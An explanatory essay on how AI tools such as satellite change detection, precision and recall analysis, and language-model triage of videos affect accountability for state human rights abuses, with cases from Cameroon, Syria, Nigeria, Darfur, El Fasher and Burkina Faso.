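# Whether AI strengthens or weakens accountability for human rights abuses by states

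## What it takes to hold a state to account

Human rights law forbids states to kill people unlawfully, torture them, make them disappear or drive them from their homes, and it obliges states to punish officials who do. Enforcement is weak because international law rests largely on consent, and there is no world legislature, world police force or court that every state must obey. Dulka (2023) points out in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in International Human Rights Law* that the states charged with protecting rights are often the ones violating them. Accountability means establishing that an abuse happened, attributing it to those responsible, and securing consequences or redress.

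Investigators now use artificial intelligence to compare satellite images of the same place on different dates (change detection) and to rank thousands of videos or documents so that people first review the items most likely to be relevant (triage). Governments use related software to watch people and select targets. Almost anyone can now make synthetic media, meaning images, video, audio or text that AI has generated or materially altered. Whether victims gain or lose depends a good deal on which steps of the accountability process AI affects.

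### From an abuse to a consequence

Six things must happen for a state to be held to account: someone records the abuse, the record survives, someone finds and verifies it, someone shows who did it, an audience or a court believes the finding, and a body with power acts on it. All six more or less happened in a case from Cameroon.

In the spring of 2015, near the town of Zelevet in the far north of Cameroon, soldiers accused two women of involvement with the Islamist group Boko Haram. They marched the women down a road with two children, one of them a baby tied to a woman's back, then blindfolded them and shot them. One soldier filmed the killings. Recording an abuse is the first stage of holding a state to account, and although perpetrators sometimes do it, witnesses and survivors with phones do it more often. The video did not become public until July 2018.

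Many records never get that far, because platforms remove graphic videos and phones break or disappear. Hamilton and Okeowo (2025), in *Digital Evidence*, describe an archive created because of this worry. After videos of the Myanmar army's attacks on the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, began to circulate in 2017, the human rights organisation WITNESS helped a Rohingya news site preserve them. Members of the community catalogued the videos. They knew that Alel Chaung and Aley Chaung were different village tracts, whereas an outsider would probably have taken one name for a misspelling of the other.

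Cameroon's government called the Zelevet video fake news. According to BBC News' *Cameroon soldiers jailed for killing women and children*, its spokesman said that the scene was in Mali and that soldiers in that part of Cameroon wore different uniforms. Amnesty International's experts examined the uniforms and weapons and listened for clues to names and ranks in the soldiers' speech. A group of open-source investigators, who establish facts from publicly available posts, videos, maps and satellite images, found the exact spot. Amnesty International UK's *Cameroon* (2019) describes both efforts. The investigators also narrowed the date to between 20 March and 5 April 2015, according to The Intercept (2018). BBC Africa Eye, the broadcaster's investigative team, identified three of the men who fired. This is called attribution, which means showing which force, unit or person committed an act,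 as distinct from showing that it happened.

NGOs and journalists did this work in Cameroon. Elsewhere, UN commissions of inquiry do it under a mandate from states, and police and prosecutors do it for trial. The *Berkeley Protocol*, the UN human rights office's manual for open-source investigations, distinguishes crime-based evidence, which shows that a crime took place, from linkage evidence, which ties a particular person to it. To use such material in court, lawyers must typically show that it is authentic and account for its chain of custody, the record of who held it, when, and what they did to it. The manual's investigation cycle has six phases: online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and investigative analysis (Fortuna 2025, *Berkeley Protocol*). All six fall in the middle of the accountability chain, and after them other people must still believe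 the findings and act on them.

Cameroon's government reversed its position and arrested seven soldiers over the killings. In September 2020 a military court sentenced four of them to ten years in prison. A fifth got two years for filming the killings and sharing the footage, even though that footage had made the case possible. The court acquitted the other two because it found they had only watched. Human Rights Watch (2020) objected that the court held the trial behind closed doors and published no reasoning. One lawyer who had seen the case file could not tell what evidence the judges had relied on.

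### Who pays, and in what currency

Those prison terms are one kind of accountability, individual criminal liability. It requires proof about a particular person, and the higher that person's rank, the harder the proof is to get. A video that shows who pulled the trigger will seldom show who gave the order. Maximilienne Ngo Mbe, who directs a network of human rights defenders in Central Africa, complained to Africanews (2020) that the men who got ten years were not the ones who had ordered the murders.

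A state can be held responsible without anyone identifying the individual perpetrators. If the men in the video were Cameroonian soldiers on duty, Cameroon is in principle responsible for their actions and owes redress. This can include money, but Forgione and Mahadinah, writing on the Red Cross committee's law blog in July 2026, also count public acknowledgement, formal apology and commemoration among the recognised forms of reparation. Finding a forum is difficult because a state must have accepted a court's jurisdiction before anyone can bring it there. Within Cameroon, military courts allow victims' families to bring a civil claim, but nobody filed one in the Zelevet case.

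States can also face political and reputational penalties, which don't require a court ruling. By the time of the Zelevet investigation, the United States had authorised roughly $200 million in security aid for Cameroon since 2015. In February 2019 it scaled back its military assistance, a decision that DW attributes to videos of abuses that Amnesty and the media had documented. Later that year it moved to withdraw trade privileges, Human Rights Watch (2019) reported. Both measures responded to a pattern of abuse, so they can be credited only partly to the Zelevet video. Political penalties come faster than court judgments and need less proof, but a later government can undo them, and the loss of trade privileges hurts exporters who took no part in the abuses.

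The distinction matters for AI because a tool can help with one kind of accountability and not another. Software that finds burned villages in satellite images might support a case against a state whose army was the only force in the area, but it would be very little help in identifying the colonel who gave the order. Software that matches faces might identify a private without helping to show that a general was responsible.

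### Two opposing theses

Looking for human rights abuses used to require scarce experts and access to the place where they happened. The hopeful argument is that AI makes the search easier, so more abuses come to light, governments expect to get caught more often, and abuse becomes riskier for them. Dulka's survey gives examples, such as using AI to count destroyed villages in satellite images of Darfur. It also lists other benefits, including better tracking over time and sparing human reviewers some of the traumatic material.

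The argument that AI weakens accountability has two parts, and either could be true without the other. The first concerns automated repression. A government that can trace who filmed a shooting or spoke to an investigator can stop evidence at its source, and when a program helps pick targets, each official can blame someone or something else. The second concerns fabrication. Hamilton and Okeowo argue that until recently only well-resourced actors, commonly states, could mount campaigns that undermined people's trust in footage. Generative AI lets anyone with a stable internet connection make convincing fakes. An accused government can then dismiss genuine footage as fake, a benefit legal scholars call the liar's dividend, while those who filmed it have to prove it is real beyond any conceivable doubt.

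Evidence that AI strengthens accountability has to show an effect on the later stages of the process, where states face consequences or change their behavior. Totals of archived videos or flagged villages measure only the early stages. Stronger evidence would be a case in which software found something that people would have missed or found too late, and the finding led to a charge, a sanction or a payment. A fall in abuse where monitoring had begun, compared with similar places where it hadn't, would be stronger still, if there were also some check that the killing had not simply moved indoors.

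Evidence that AI weakens accountability would include witnesses who fell silent after surveillance expanded, courts or publics that rejected genuine footage because fakes had become common, and officials who escaped blame by citing a machine's recommendation. The search for evidence of either view is biased, because the cases that reach a courtroom or a law journal are mostly the ones where evidence survived, and nobody can count the videos that frightened witnesses deleted. Dulka, Hamilton and Okeowo all argue from case studies, which can show that a mechanism exists but reveal little about how often it prevails.

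AI may well strengthen accountability for some abuses and weaken it for others. It may become easier to prove that villages were burned, but harder to prove a single shooting recorded on only one phone.

### Why more documentation is not more accountability

Some invented numbers show the problem. Suppose an abuse has an even chance of getting through each of the first five stages, and that a body with power acts on one in fifty of the cases that reach it. About one abuse in 1,600 then ends in a consequence. If technology made the first five stages perfect, the figure would rise to one in fifty. That is a 32-fold gain, so the optimists have a point. But one in fifty is also the ceiling, and better cameras or software cannot lift it. (The sum treats the stages as independent, which they aren't quite. Mounting evidence made the Zelevet killings harder to deny, and that presumably helped to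 bring about the arrests.)

In a real case from Syria, every step towards accountability succeeded until the last. In April 2013 a military intelligence officer and a militiaman shot blindfolded civilians into a pit in Tadamon, a district of Damascus, while a colleague filmed them in high definition. Researchers received the leaked videos in 2019. New Lines' *How a Massacre of Nearly 300 in Syria Was Revealed* describes how analysts confirmed the location from the nine pillars of a building beside the pit, and how the researchers, after months of browsing Facebook, recognised the officer by a scar on his left eyebrow. They then befriended him online under a false identity and interviewed him on video. The footage became public in April 2022.

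The officer, Amjad Youssef, stayed free for four more years. The evidence against him changed far less after 2022 than the government did. Syrian authorities arrested him in April 2026, sixteen months after the Assad government fell, and his file reached the public prosecutor only in November, according to Emarat Al Youm's *قُتِل فيها 500 مدني.. محاكمة أمجد يوسف في "مجزرة التضامن"* (2026).

Even excellent footage left unclear how many people died and whether Youssef acted under orders. New Lines puts the dead at 288, 41 of whom die on camera in the three main videos, while Emarat Al Youm, following a Syrian news channel, gives more than 500. Youssef told his interrogators that he had acted without orders, to avenge his brother. A former militiaman who knew him says in Justice Info's *Justice for Tadamon* (2026) that the orders came from the sector commander, who had received them from his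 own superiors. The videos cannot show which account is true, so they cannot establish whether Youssef's superiors were also responsible.

A government willing to prosecute abuses also needs laws it can use. A lawyer quoted by Justice Info noted that Syrian law sets a ten-year time limit for prosecuting murder and has no clear provisions on crimes against humanity. In the first such trial, the Damascus court relied directly on international law instead, and in August 2026 it convicted a former security chief, Atef Najib, and eight absent co-defendants, including Bashar al-Assad (Human Rights Watch, 2026). Until then, most of the legal action had come from foreign courts. Justice Info's *Justice for Syria* found a record number of Syrian cases under universal jurisdiction, which lets a country try grave crimes committed elsewhere, and no domestic trials for Assad-era crimes in the first year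 after the regime fell.

Accountability can also fail because people don't believe the evidence. In October 2020 Nigerian security forces fired on unarmed protesters at the Lekki Toll Gate in Lagos while a protester streamed the scene live on Instagram. The army first denied being there and then admitted it. The government maintained that nobody had died, and it froze the bank accounts of nineteen protesters. Hamilton and Okeowo report that activists felt defeated by the volume of disinformation, and that many felt vindicated only when CNN published an investigation a month later. A year after the shooting the information minister was still calling it a "phantom massacre". This happened before generative AI became cheap, which suggests that the technology did not create the problem, though it may make it worse.

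It is also unclear whether a conviction deters later abuses. In February 2020, while the Zelevet soldiers were on trial, Cameroonian soldiers killed 21 civilians in the village of Ngarbuh, and the government again denied it at first. One massacre can't show that the trial had no effect, since nobody knows how many there would have been without it. But it gives little reason to hope that exposure alone would change how the army behaves.

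### What an alarm is worth

Software that searches for abuses produces alarms, and an alarm becomes documentation only after somebody has checked it. Two measures of the alarms' quality are recall, the share of real abuses that the software finds, and precision, the share of its alarms that are right. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of real abuses among everything the software examines.

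If an army has destroyed 100 of 10,000 villages, a base rate of 1%, a detector with 90% recall finds 90 of the destroyed villages. If the detector also has a false alarm rate of 5%, it wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 intact villages.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Intact | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of 585 alarms, 90 are real, which is a precision of about 15%. A supplier could truthfully advertise this detector as 95% accurate, because it classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 villages correctly. (A detector that never flagged anything would score 99%.)

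The result is excellent for triage. An analyst who checks the 585 flagged villages will find 90 destroyed ones, compared with about six among 585 villages picked at random. But an organisation that published the whole list as an accusation would be wrong about 495 villages, and the accused ministry could discredit the rest of the list with a photograph of just one intact village.

Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.5% would raise precision to about 64%. In a region where the army had destroyed half of the villages, even the original detector would do better than that, with about 95% of its alarms correct. A precision figure measured during a scorched-earth campaign is therefore a poor guide to how the same software will perform in a country mostly at peace.

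## Finding destruction and killings in satellite images

Investigators use satellite images when they can't get to the site of an abuse. A government can refuse visas and cut the phone network, but it can't easily hide a burned village from above unless someone withholds the images. Searching the images is hard when the area is large. Darfur, in western Sudan, covers roughly 500,000 square kilometres, too much for a team of analysts to examine closely every week. Software can help, but its limits depend first on the satellite's sensor.

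### What the sensors record

Optical satellites photograph reflected sunlight. The sharpest commercial images have pixels 30 to 50 cm across, so an adult lying on the ground covers only a handful of them. The company Planet sells images with 3 m pixels and photographs most places almost daily. The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with 10 m pixels, which are small enough to show a burned village but far too large to show a body.

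Sharp satellite images are expensive. Racek, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised detection of building destruction during war*, put the price of new ones at about $25 to $50 per square kilometre, or $9,125 to $18,250 for one day's coverage of the Gaza Strip. Photographing all of Ukraine once would cost $13.9 million, according to Ballinger (2024), in *Open Access Battle Damage Detection via Pixel-Wise T-Test on Sentinel-1 Imagery*. Cloud also obscures many images, however much is spent on them. *Pixel-Wise T-Test* (2023), an earlier paper on the method Ballinger describes, reports that only 52 of the 262 images Planet's satellites took of the Ukrainian city of Mariupol in 2022 were free of cloud.

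Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) works at night and through cloud because the satellite sends out its own microwave pulses and records the echoes. The European Space Agency's Sentinel-1 radar images are free, and each satellite repeats the same track every 12 days. Each pixel records the echo's strength and its phase, which is the point in the wave's cycle at which it came back. A standing wall and the ground in front of it form a corner that bounces the pulse straight back to the satellite, while rubble scatters it in all directions. Radar can therefore show that a building has changed, but nobody could recognise a body or a uniform in a radar image.

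People still do most change detection by eye. *Remote sensing analysis for documenting human rights violations* (2025) reviews 51 studies published between 2006 and 2023. Most relied on visual interpretation, and only eleven used machine learning. The UN's satellite centre, UNOSAT, also marks damaged buildings by hand, and researchers then judge their algorithms against its marks. When a paper on war damage reports that its software is accurate, it usually means that the software agreed with UN analysts who looked at sharper images. Anyone seeking to confirm the damage has seldom visited the buildings.

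### A damage test simple enough to do by hand

Ballinger's Pixel-Wise T-Test relies on war damage being a single, lasting change. An apartment block looks much the same for years before it is bombed, and the rubble looks much the same afterwards because nobody rebuilds while the fighting continues. An airport or railway station, by contrast, changes all the time.

The user first picks the date on which the fighting began. The program collects a year of Sentinel-1 images from before that date, about 30 of them, and about two months of images from the period under examination, usually five. For every 10 m pixel it then calculates

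$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1^2}{n_1} + \dfrac{s_2^2}{n_2}}}$$

where $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the pixel's average echo strength before and after, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations (how much the echo normally varies from image to image), and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of images. A large $t$ means that the echo has changed by a lot compared with its usual variation.

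Suppose the echo from a house averaged −5 decibels before the war with a standard deviation of 1, and averages −8 afterwards with a standard deviation of 1.2. With 30 images before and five after, $t$ is about 5.3. If the echo from a railway yard fell by the same 3 decibels, but its standard deviation was 4 in both periods, $t$ would be only about 1.6. (These numbers are invented.)

The program repeats the calculation for the satellite's northbound and southbound passes and for two polarisations of the radar wave, which gives four values of $t$ per pixel. It keeps the largest absolute value, because destruction can either strengthen or weaken the echo. A collapsed house usually returns less of the pulse, but a flat warehouse roof, which reflects the pulse away from the satellite when intact, may return more once it is broken up. Finally, the program averages the pixel values inside each building's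 outline and flags the building if the average exceeds a cutoff.

All of this is ordinary statistics, with no machine learning. An opposing expert could check every step with a calculator, which is an advantage when the accused government disputes the result.

Ballinger tested it on 633,199 buildings in 12 cities in Ukraine, Gaza, Syria and Iraq. Given a random damaged building and a random undamaged one, it scores the damaged one higher 88% of the time in Ukraine and 81% in Gaza. (This measure is called the area under the curve, or AUC, and guessing would give 50%.) With one cutoff for all 12 cities, recall was 73% and precision only 40%, weighted by building area. Half of the falsely flagged buildings were within 31 m of a building that the UN had marked as damaged, and some of the falsely flagged buildings may have had wall damage that analysts could not see from directly above.

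Later results on the software's download page, PyPI's *Pixel-Wise T-Test*, cover 873,072 buildings and show how much the precision depends on the city.

| City | Buildings damaged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza | 57% | 70% | 88% |
| Mariupol | 31% | 61% | 86% |
| Mosul | 12% | 35% | 50% |
| Bucha | 1.6% | 98% | 57% |
| Kharkiv | 0.85% | 30% | 28% |
| Melitopol | 0.23% | 2% | 5% |
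| Sumy | 0.08% | 4% | 4% |

Precision is usually much lower where little was damaged, as expected, because false alarms make up a larger share of the detections. Bucha is an exception. In Sumy, the software was practically useless for finding damage despite being 99.5% accurate. The 2024 results also somewhat overstate the software's performance, because Ballinger chose the cutoffs using the UN's labels for the same cities. An investigator in the first month of a new war would not have such labels.

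The test is good evidence that an army wrecked a neighbourhood. But using it alone to allege that a specific clinic was hit would be reckless, especially since 26% of the buildings in the 2024 study were smaller than one pixel.

### Does training help?

A classifier can be trained to recognise damage from labelled examples. In *An open-source tool for mapping war destruction at scale in Ukraine*, Dietrich, Peters and colleagues (2025) trained a random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees, on UNOSAT's labels and the same free radar images. They also ran the t-test on their test set, where the classifier did modestly better, with 67% precision and 85% recall against 62% and 76% for the t-test.

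The same classifier misses more damage when it is set to raise fewer false alarms. When Dietrich and colleagues raised the cutoff until 90% of alarms were right, recall fell to 46.5%, so the software missed more than half of the damage. Even at that setting, it put a far larger share of Ukraine's damage in regions distant from the front than the World Bank did, apparently because it confused building work with destruction.

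A trained model also works less well in places it wasn't trained on. Ballinger describes a study of Syria in which Mueller and colleagues trained a neural network on sharp optical images. It reached an AUC of 0.87 in Raqqa when its training data included that city, but only 0.58 when it was trained solely on Aleppo, which is not much better than guessing. The t-test scored 0.77 in Raqqa with far blurrier images and no training. Human rights investigators often work in places with no labelled data, so I expect the t-test to be the safer default at the start of a war, and a trained classifier to replace it once analysts have labelled enough buildings by hand.

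Racek and colleagues' method also needs no training, but it uses the phase of the radar echo. It calculates coherence, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how similar two radar images of the same spot are. Coherence stays high when a building stands undisturbed for 12 days and drops if the building collapses. For each pixel, the program records how coherence changes from one 12-day period to the next, fits a smooth trend to remove slow changes such as seasonal ones, and estimates the pixel's usual noise in a way that a single bombing can't distort. It then calculates how unlikely the latest drop would be from noise alone. The method needs only one image from after an attack and at least eight from before, whereas the t-test needs about two months of images from after the attack.

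Researchers tested a method for finding destroyed buildings in satellite images in three places. After the explosion in Beirut's harbour in August 2020, it identified destroyed buildings with 86% precision and 96% recall, in a test where 1% of the buildings were destroyed. But harbour warehouses are large and easy to classify. In central Mariupol, the cutoff that had worked best in Beirut gave 80% precision and only 43% recall. In Gaza, the method estimated that 10.7% of buildings had been destroyed by late March 2024, while UNOSAT's figure for 1 April was 15.4%. Before the war, it had wrongly flagged an average of 0.021% of Gaza's buildings in each period, or about 36 out of 172,916.

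Thirty-six false alarms matter little when thousands of buildings have been destroyed, but they would far outnumber the real cases in a search for three demolished homes. Racek and colleagues advise against using the method to look for a few destroyed buildings in a wide area. Ballinger avoids coherence, partly because it reacts to tiny changes and partly because standard processing coarsens the pixels to 40 m, though Racek and colleagues keep them at 20 m. It is unclear which approach is better, because each team tests on different buildings and defines "undamaged" differently. More recent work tries to combine types of data. For example, *Fusion of AlphaEarth Embeddings and Sentinel-1 Time-Series* (Ślesiński, Karwowska and Lewińska, 2026) combines radar, which is noisy on its own, with image features learned by a neural network.

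### Burned villages in Darfur

Human rights groups tried to automate this work before most of these papers appeared. In 2016 Amnesty International documented a new wave of attacks on villages in Darfur by the Sudanese government and allied militias. It then asked volunteers to find villages in satellite images and identify those destroyed between 2014 and 2016. According to Amnesty's *Using artificial intelligence to scale up human rights research*, 28,600 people from 147 countries made 13 million annotations covering more than 300,000 square kilometres. Two machine learning researchers, Julien Cornebise and Daniel Worrall, used the annotations to train a model and ran it over 500,000 square kilometres. Amnesty's researchers could then correct the results on a map.

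A later version, built with the company Element AI, used a neural network first trained on everyday photographs and then adjusted to recognise destruction. On test images labelled by experts, it had a precision of 85% and a recall of 81%. Amnesty concluded that only 15% of the model's alerts would be false if it were used across Darfur.

The model's alerts would probably be right much less often across Darfur than in the test, where its precision was 85%. It wrongly flagged about 12% of the test tiles that showed no destruction, so it could reach that precision only if close to half of the test tiles showed destruction. Most of Darfur is empty land or intact villages. If one tile in a hundred showed destruction, about 6% of the alerts would be right. The model could still have saved analysts a great deal of time, since they would have had to check only about an eighth of the tiles, but far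 more of those tiles would have been false alarms than Amnesty's figures suggested.

The main obstacle was money. A single set of high-resolution images covering all of Darfur would have cost several million dollars, and the project depended on donated images and subsidised engineers. Amnesty wrote that organisations like it could not yet use such tools routinely in their research.

Cheaper daily images have since made faster searches possible. *Near-Real-Time Conflict-Related Fire Detection in Sudan Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Atwal, Pfoser and Rothbart, 2025) describes software that looks for fires and burn scars in Planet's 3 m images. The software divides each image into tiles about 100 m across, and a neural network compresses each tile into 128 numbers that summarise its appearance. The software raises an alarm if a tile's numbers change enough between images taken before and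 after an incident. The network was trained on images of floods, fires and other disasters, with no labelled examples from Sudan. Results are ready 24 to 30 hours after the satellite takes the picture, and most of that time is spent waiting for Planet to deliver it.

At five sites attacked in April and May 2024, precision ranged from 60% to 80% and recall from 64% to 83%. Results were weakest in the village of Jaranga and the city of El Fasher, where older burn scars made detection harder. In El Fasher, a conventional statistical method found 50% of the burned tiles and the neural network found 66%. But the team chose incidents that other sources had already reported and for which clear images existed. The test therefore measures how well the software outlines known fires, and gives little indication of how many false alarms an analyst would face when monitoring all of Sudan or how many fires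 clouds would hide.

The five sites also show that detecting damage does not establish who caused it. Sudan's army reportedly carried out the airstrike that burned Gandahar Market in Omdurman, while its enemies led the attacks on the villages. The software flagged both in the same way. Investigators learned who was responsible from reports and interviews.

### El Fasher

El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur, fell to the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) on 26 October 2025 after a siege of nearly 18 months. The RSF is a paramilitary force that has been at war with the army of Sudan's recognised government since April 2023, so the killings that followed the city's fall were not abuses by that government's forces. The case is still the best example of what satellites can do when nobody can reach the area, and investigators can use the same methods to examine an army's conduct. After an air attack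 on a hospital in El Daein on 20 March 2026, the research group that had studied El Fasher concluded that Sudan's armed forces had targeted the hospital, according to the Sudanese news outlet Dabanga.

That group, the Humanitarian Research Lab at the Yale School of Public Health, had followed El Fasher throughout the siege, and in images from 27 October its analysts noticed reddish ground and objects consistent with bodies that earlier images did not show, according to Sudan Tribune's *Yale report points to ethnic cleansing, war crimes in Sudan's El-Fasher* (2025). The next day the lab published images of the maternity hospital with piles of white objects 1.1 to 1.9 m long, about the length of a person lying flat or with bent limbs. A day later the World Health Organization announced that attackers had killed more than 460 patients and staff there. Justice Info's *In Sudan, satellite images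 uncover atrocities in El-Fasher* sets out this sequence, which matters because the measurements came before the announcement.

In December the lab published a much fuller report. Its analysts had examined about 700 square kilometres in and around the city and found at least 150 clusters of objects consistent with human remains, all of which first appeared between 26 October and 1 November. According to JURIST's *Yale researchers document evidence of mass killings in Sudan's El-Fasher* (2025), they judged the clusters by size, timing and nearby red stains that later turned brown, as blood does. They found 38 such stains, 33 of them linked to clusters. To distinguish the objects from ordinary debris, the lab tracked what happened to them over time. Dabanga's *Yale lab 'confirms RSF mass killings and cover-up in El Fasher'* reports that the objects burned, disappeared or ended up underground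 in a way that debris did not.

By 28 November, 108 of the 150 clusters had changed in size and 57 were no longer visible. The analysts also recorded at least 20 cases of burning and eight patches of disturbed earth. In the weeks before the city fell, about 90 burial mounds appeared in the cemetery of the Daraja Oula neighbourhood, the last big refuge for civilians, but none appeared in the month after. The lab concluded from the images that the RSF was destroying the evidence of mass killing.

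Evidence from the ground supported this reading. The RSF's social media posts showed bodies at some of the locations. Nathaniel Raymond, who runs the lab, told Justice Info that after the city fell the fighters posted more videos of themselves killing people than ever before, and that his team matched these to satellite images to work out where and when the killings took place. A resident, Mohamed Hassan, said that fighters in Daraja Oula had brought dozens of families into the street, separated the men from the women and children, and shot men at random. Satellite images could not have established these details, which come from his account in Middle East Eye's *Sudan's RSF conducting campaign to cover up mass atrocities in el-Fasher*.

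The lab expressed high confidence that the RSF had carried out widespread and systematic mass killing, but not that all the disturbed earth was mass graves. It assessed that the RSF had disposed of objects consistent with human remains "likely in the tens of thousands", but it also warned that its evidence could not be used to estimate how many people had died. Those statements seem to conflict, and The New Arab's *RSF destroying evidence of atrocities in Sudan* reported the tens of thousands as an estimate of the death toll. Raymond had said in November that his staff measured piles of bodies as they grew and did not count individual remains, so it is hard to see how the images alone could support a total.

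As far as the published accounts show, AI played very little part in this work. They describe people tagging and measuring piles, comparing dates, and checking videos against images, and none of them credits an algorithm with finding a cluster. The lab does have experience with automation. In The Record's *Tracking atrocities in Sudan*, a 2023 interview, Raymond recalled that his first monitoring project in Sudan, which began in 2010, used string and markers on a laminated map. By 2015 he and his colleagues were adapting a NASA crater-detection algorithm to find the roofs of huts, so that they could count burned ones faster. He also said that AI helped to sift the large volume of incoming data but could make the work worse if someone set it up badly. Similar software may have assisted at El Fasher, but the decisive improvement was the supply of frequent, sharp commercial images, with experienced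 people to read them.

Consequences have come more slowly than the images. The RSF's leader, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, announced an investigation into what he called violations by his soldiers, and the International Criminal Court prosecutor's office said in November that the atrocities might amount to war crimes and crimes against humanity. The RSF did not respond to the December report, according to The Star's *Sudan's RSF trying to cover up mass killings in el-Fasher* (2025). The lab asked the UN Security Council to secure access to the city while evidence could still be collected. Raymond bases his hope on Srebrenica, where aerial images taken after the 1995 massacre eventually helped to bring charges against the Bosnian Serb commander Ratko Mladić, who received a life sentence.

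Publicity also seems to have made RSF fighters more careful about what they showed. After the international outcry, they posted far fewer videos, and Raymond said that hardly any of the remaining ones contained metadata, the embedded details of when and where someone filmed. It is unknown whether publicity made them kill fewer people. When asked in 2023 whether monitoring protected anyone, Raymond said he had not found a way to measure it.

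### What the images leave out

At El Fasher, the analysts saw vehicles of the kinds the RSF uses near at least 31 of the 150 clusters. Attributing the other clusters to the RSF depends more on its control of the city, and on videos and witnesses. That evidence may be enough to blame a force that controlled the area alone, but it would be much weaker in a town where two armies were fighting street by street.

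Even experts can misread satellite images. In 2011 Raymond's team thought it had found a mass of infantry moving through a mountain pass towards a Sudanese village, until a colleague from a satellite company pointed out that they were longhorn cattle. Intent is even harder to judge, because a flattened house looks the same whether the army that bombed it was aiming at fighters inside or at the family that lived there. Whether the strike was a crime may depend on that intent.

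Many of the worst abuses leave little for a satellite to record. Torture in a cell is invisible from above, as is a shooting indoors if the killers leave the body where it fell. The lab could report signs of killing at possible detention sites in El Fasher only because objects were visible outside. If investigators come to rely on change detection, they will document burned villages well but not secret prisons, which will benefit governments that prefer secret prisons. Attention is also uneven between countries. The 2025 review found that a few conflicts dominate the research while others go unobserved.

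Element AI hoped to use super-resolution, which turns a coarse image into a finer one, so that Amnesty could rely on free images of Darfur, but the team ran out of time and staff before it could adapt its program. The program combined several images of the same place. Each image lines up slightly differently with the ground, so together they contain more information than any one of them, and some of the added detail is real. However, the program had only ever improved resolution threefold, and that was on images from a different satellite. The same improvement would give Sentinel-2 images pixels about 3.3 m across, still too coarse to show a body. The volunteers had worked with 0.6 m pixels, 278 of which fit inside one original Sentinel-2 pixel.

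A program that sharpens a satellite image can't recover 278 measurements from one, so it has to fill in the rest from what it learned about other places. It might draw an intact roof because most roofs in its training images were intact. If the program combines images taken before and after an attack, the result may blend the village's two states. A sharpened image can help an investigator decide which places to buy real high-resolution images of, but any measurement meant for a court should come from the pixels that the satellite recorded.

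## Sorting video, posts and captured records

Satellite images rarely show which unit destroyed a village, let alone who ordered it. Soldiers' videos, Telegram posts, television reports and intelligence files are more likely to contain clues, but investigators have far more of this material than they can watch or read. Software that sorts it can therefore help them identify who was responsible.

### A television report from Burkina Faso

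In December 2023, soldiers and militiamen in northern Burkina Faso attacked at least 16 villages and hamlets and killed hundreds of civilians, in an operation the army called Tchéfari 2 ("The Warrior's Honey 2"). Human Rights Watch's *None Can Run Away* (2026) describes the operation as an apparent reprisal for an attack on the town of Djibo by JNIM, an armed group linked to al-Qaeda. In January 2024 the state broadcaster, RTB, posted a report about the operation on its YouTube channel that named military units, officers' ranks and places.

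Human Rights Watch found the report with software it had written to go through 36,243 RTB videos and 2,476 posts from ChirpWire, a social network that JNIM uses. The software combined each video's title, description and date with a transcript from a speech recognition program. For ChirpWire posts, it also extracted any writing in images. A filter then kept only the items that mentioned armed activity or the chain of command, and a large language model listed the operations, units, names, ranks and roles in each remaining item.

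Researchers could search the resulting database by date, place, unit or officer. A search for the time and place of Tchéfari 2 brought up the RTB report, which they used to identify the units involved and to check what survivors had told them.

Most investigations of this kind go through similar steps, and people have to make a decision at each one.

| Step | What software can do | What a person must decide |
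|---|---|---|
| Collection | Download posts and record when and where it found them | Which channels to follow |
| De-duplication | Group copies of the same video | Which copy is closest to the original |
| Transcription and translation | Produce a rough text | What an unclear or slang word means |
| Classification | Rank items by likely relevance | What counts as relevant, and how far down the list to read |
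| Geolocation and dating | Fetch maps and satellite images for comparison | Whether the landmarks really match |
| Linking | Suggest that two records concern the same person or unit | Whether they do |

De-duplication matters because 20 channels may repost one video, and a careless investigator would count it as 20 pieces of evidence. An ordinary hash, or digital fingerprint, changes completely if a single bit of the file changes, so it finds only exact copies. Software can instead compute a perceptual hash from the broad pattern of light and dark in the picture. This hash stays nearly the same when a platform compresses the video.

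Dating a video is hard because the time it was posted proves only that it existed by then. In Burkina Faso, many witnesses could not remember exact dates, so Human Rights Watch's researchers narrowed them down with satellite images and records from ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data), an organisation that catalogues violent events around the world.

The last step, linking, can determine whether a commander is responsible. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders may be liable if they knew or should have known of their subordinates' crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them, so the exact date an officer took over matters. A decree of November 2022 appointed Lieutenant Colonel Eric D. Some Dabiré to command Burkina Faso's 6th Military Region, and a news article shows him in the post by June 2023. The killings in the village of Békouré took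 place in February 2023. Human Rights Watch and its partner Security Force Monitor, which researches chains of command, reported that they could not establish whether he had taken up the command by then. A language model asked to fill in the commander's name for that month might have given his anyway. It would also have had to work out that the Colonel Eric Dabiré in later articles was the same man after a promotion.

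### What the software added

Human Rights Watch says it could not otherwise have covered so much material. If the average RTB video lasted five minutes, one person would need about 3,000 hours to watch them all, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work. The lab that did the digital research has only eight staff and covers wars all over the world, according to The Independent's *The small team taking on war criminals with a laptop* (2026).

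It is harder to say how well the software worked, because Human Rights Watch's description gives no error rates. Researchers could catch a wrong rank or a garbled name by going back to the broadcast. They could not do this for relevant broadcasts that the filter had discarded, as it might if the speech recognition program misheard a village's name. The period the collection covers is also uncertain, because the report gives its start as September 2022 in the methodology and September 2021 in the appendix.

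The evidence that the killings happened came mainly from 450 interviews, along with photographs, videos and satellite images that people checked, and not from the software. The database helped connect the killings to units and commanders. Human Rights Watch named President Ibrahim Traoré and six senior officers whom it wants investigated. None of the commanders it implicated has faced trial.

An earlier investigation by the same lab had quicker results. In 2023 the lab reported that Saudi border guards had killed hundreds of Ethiopian migrants, and Germany suspended a training programme for the guards. Sam Dubberley, who directs Human Rights Watch's technology and investigations division, told The Independent that the killings then slowed for a while. He gave no figures, and the article credits the findings to satellite images and verified videos, not to AI.

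### Telegram posts nobody has time to read

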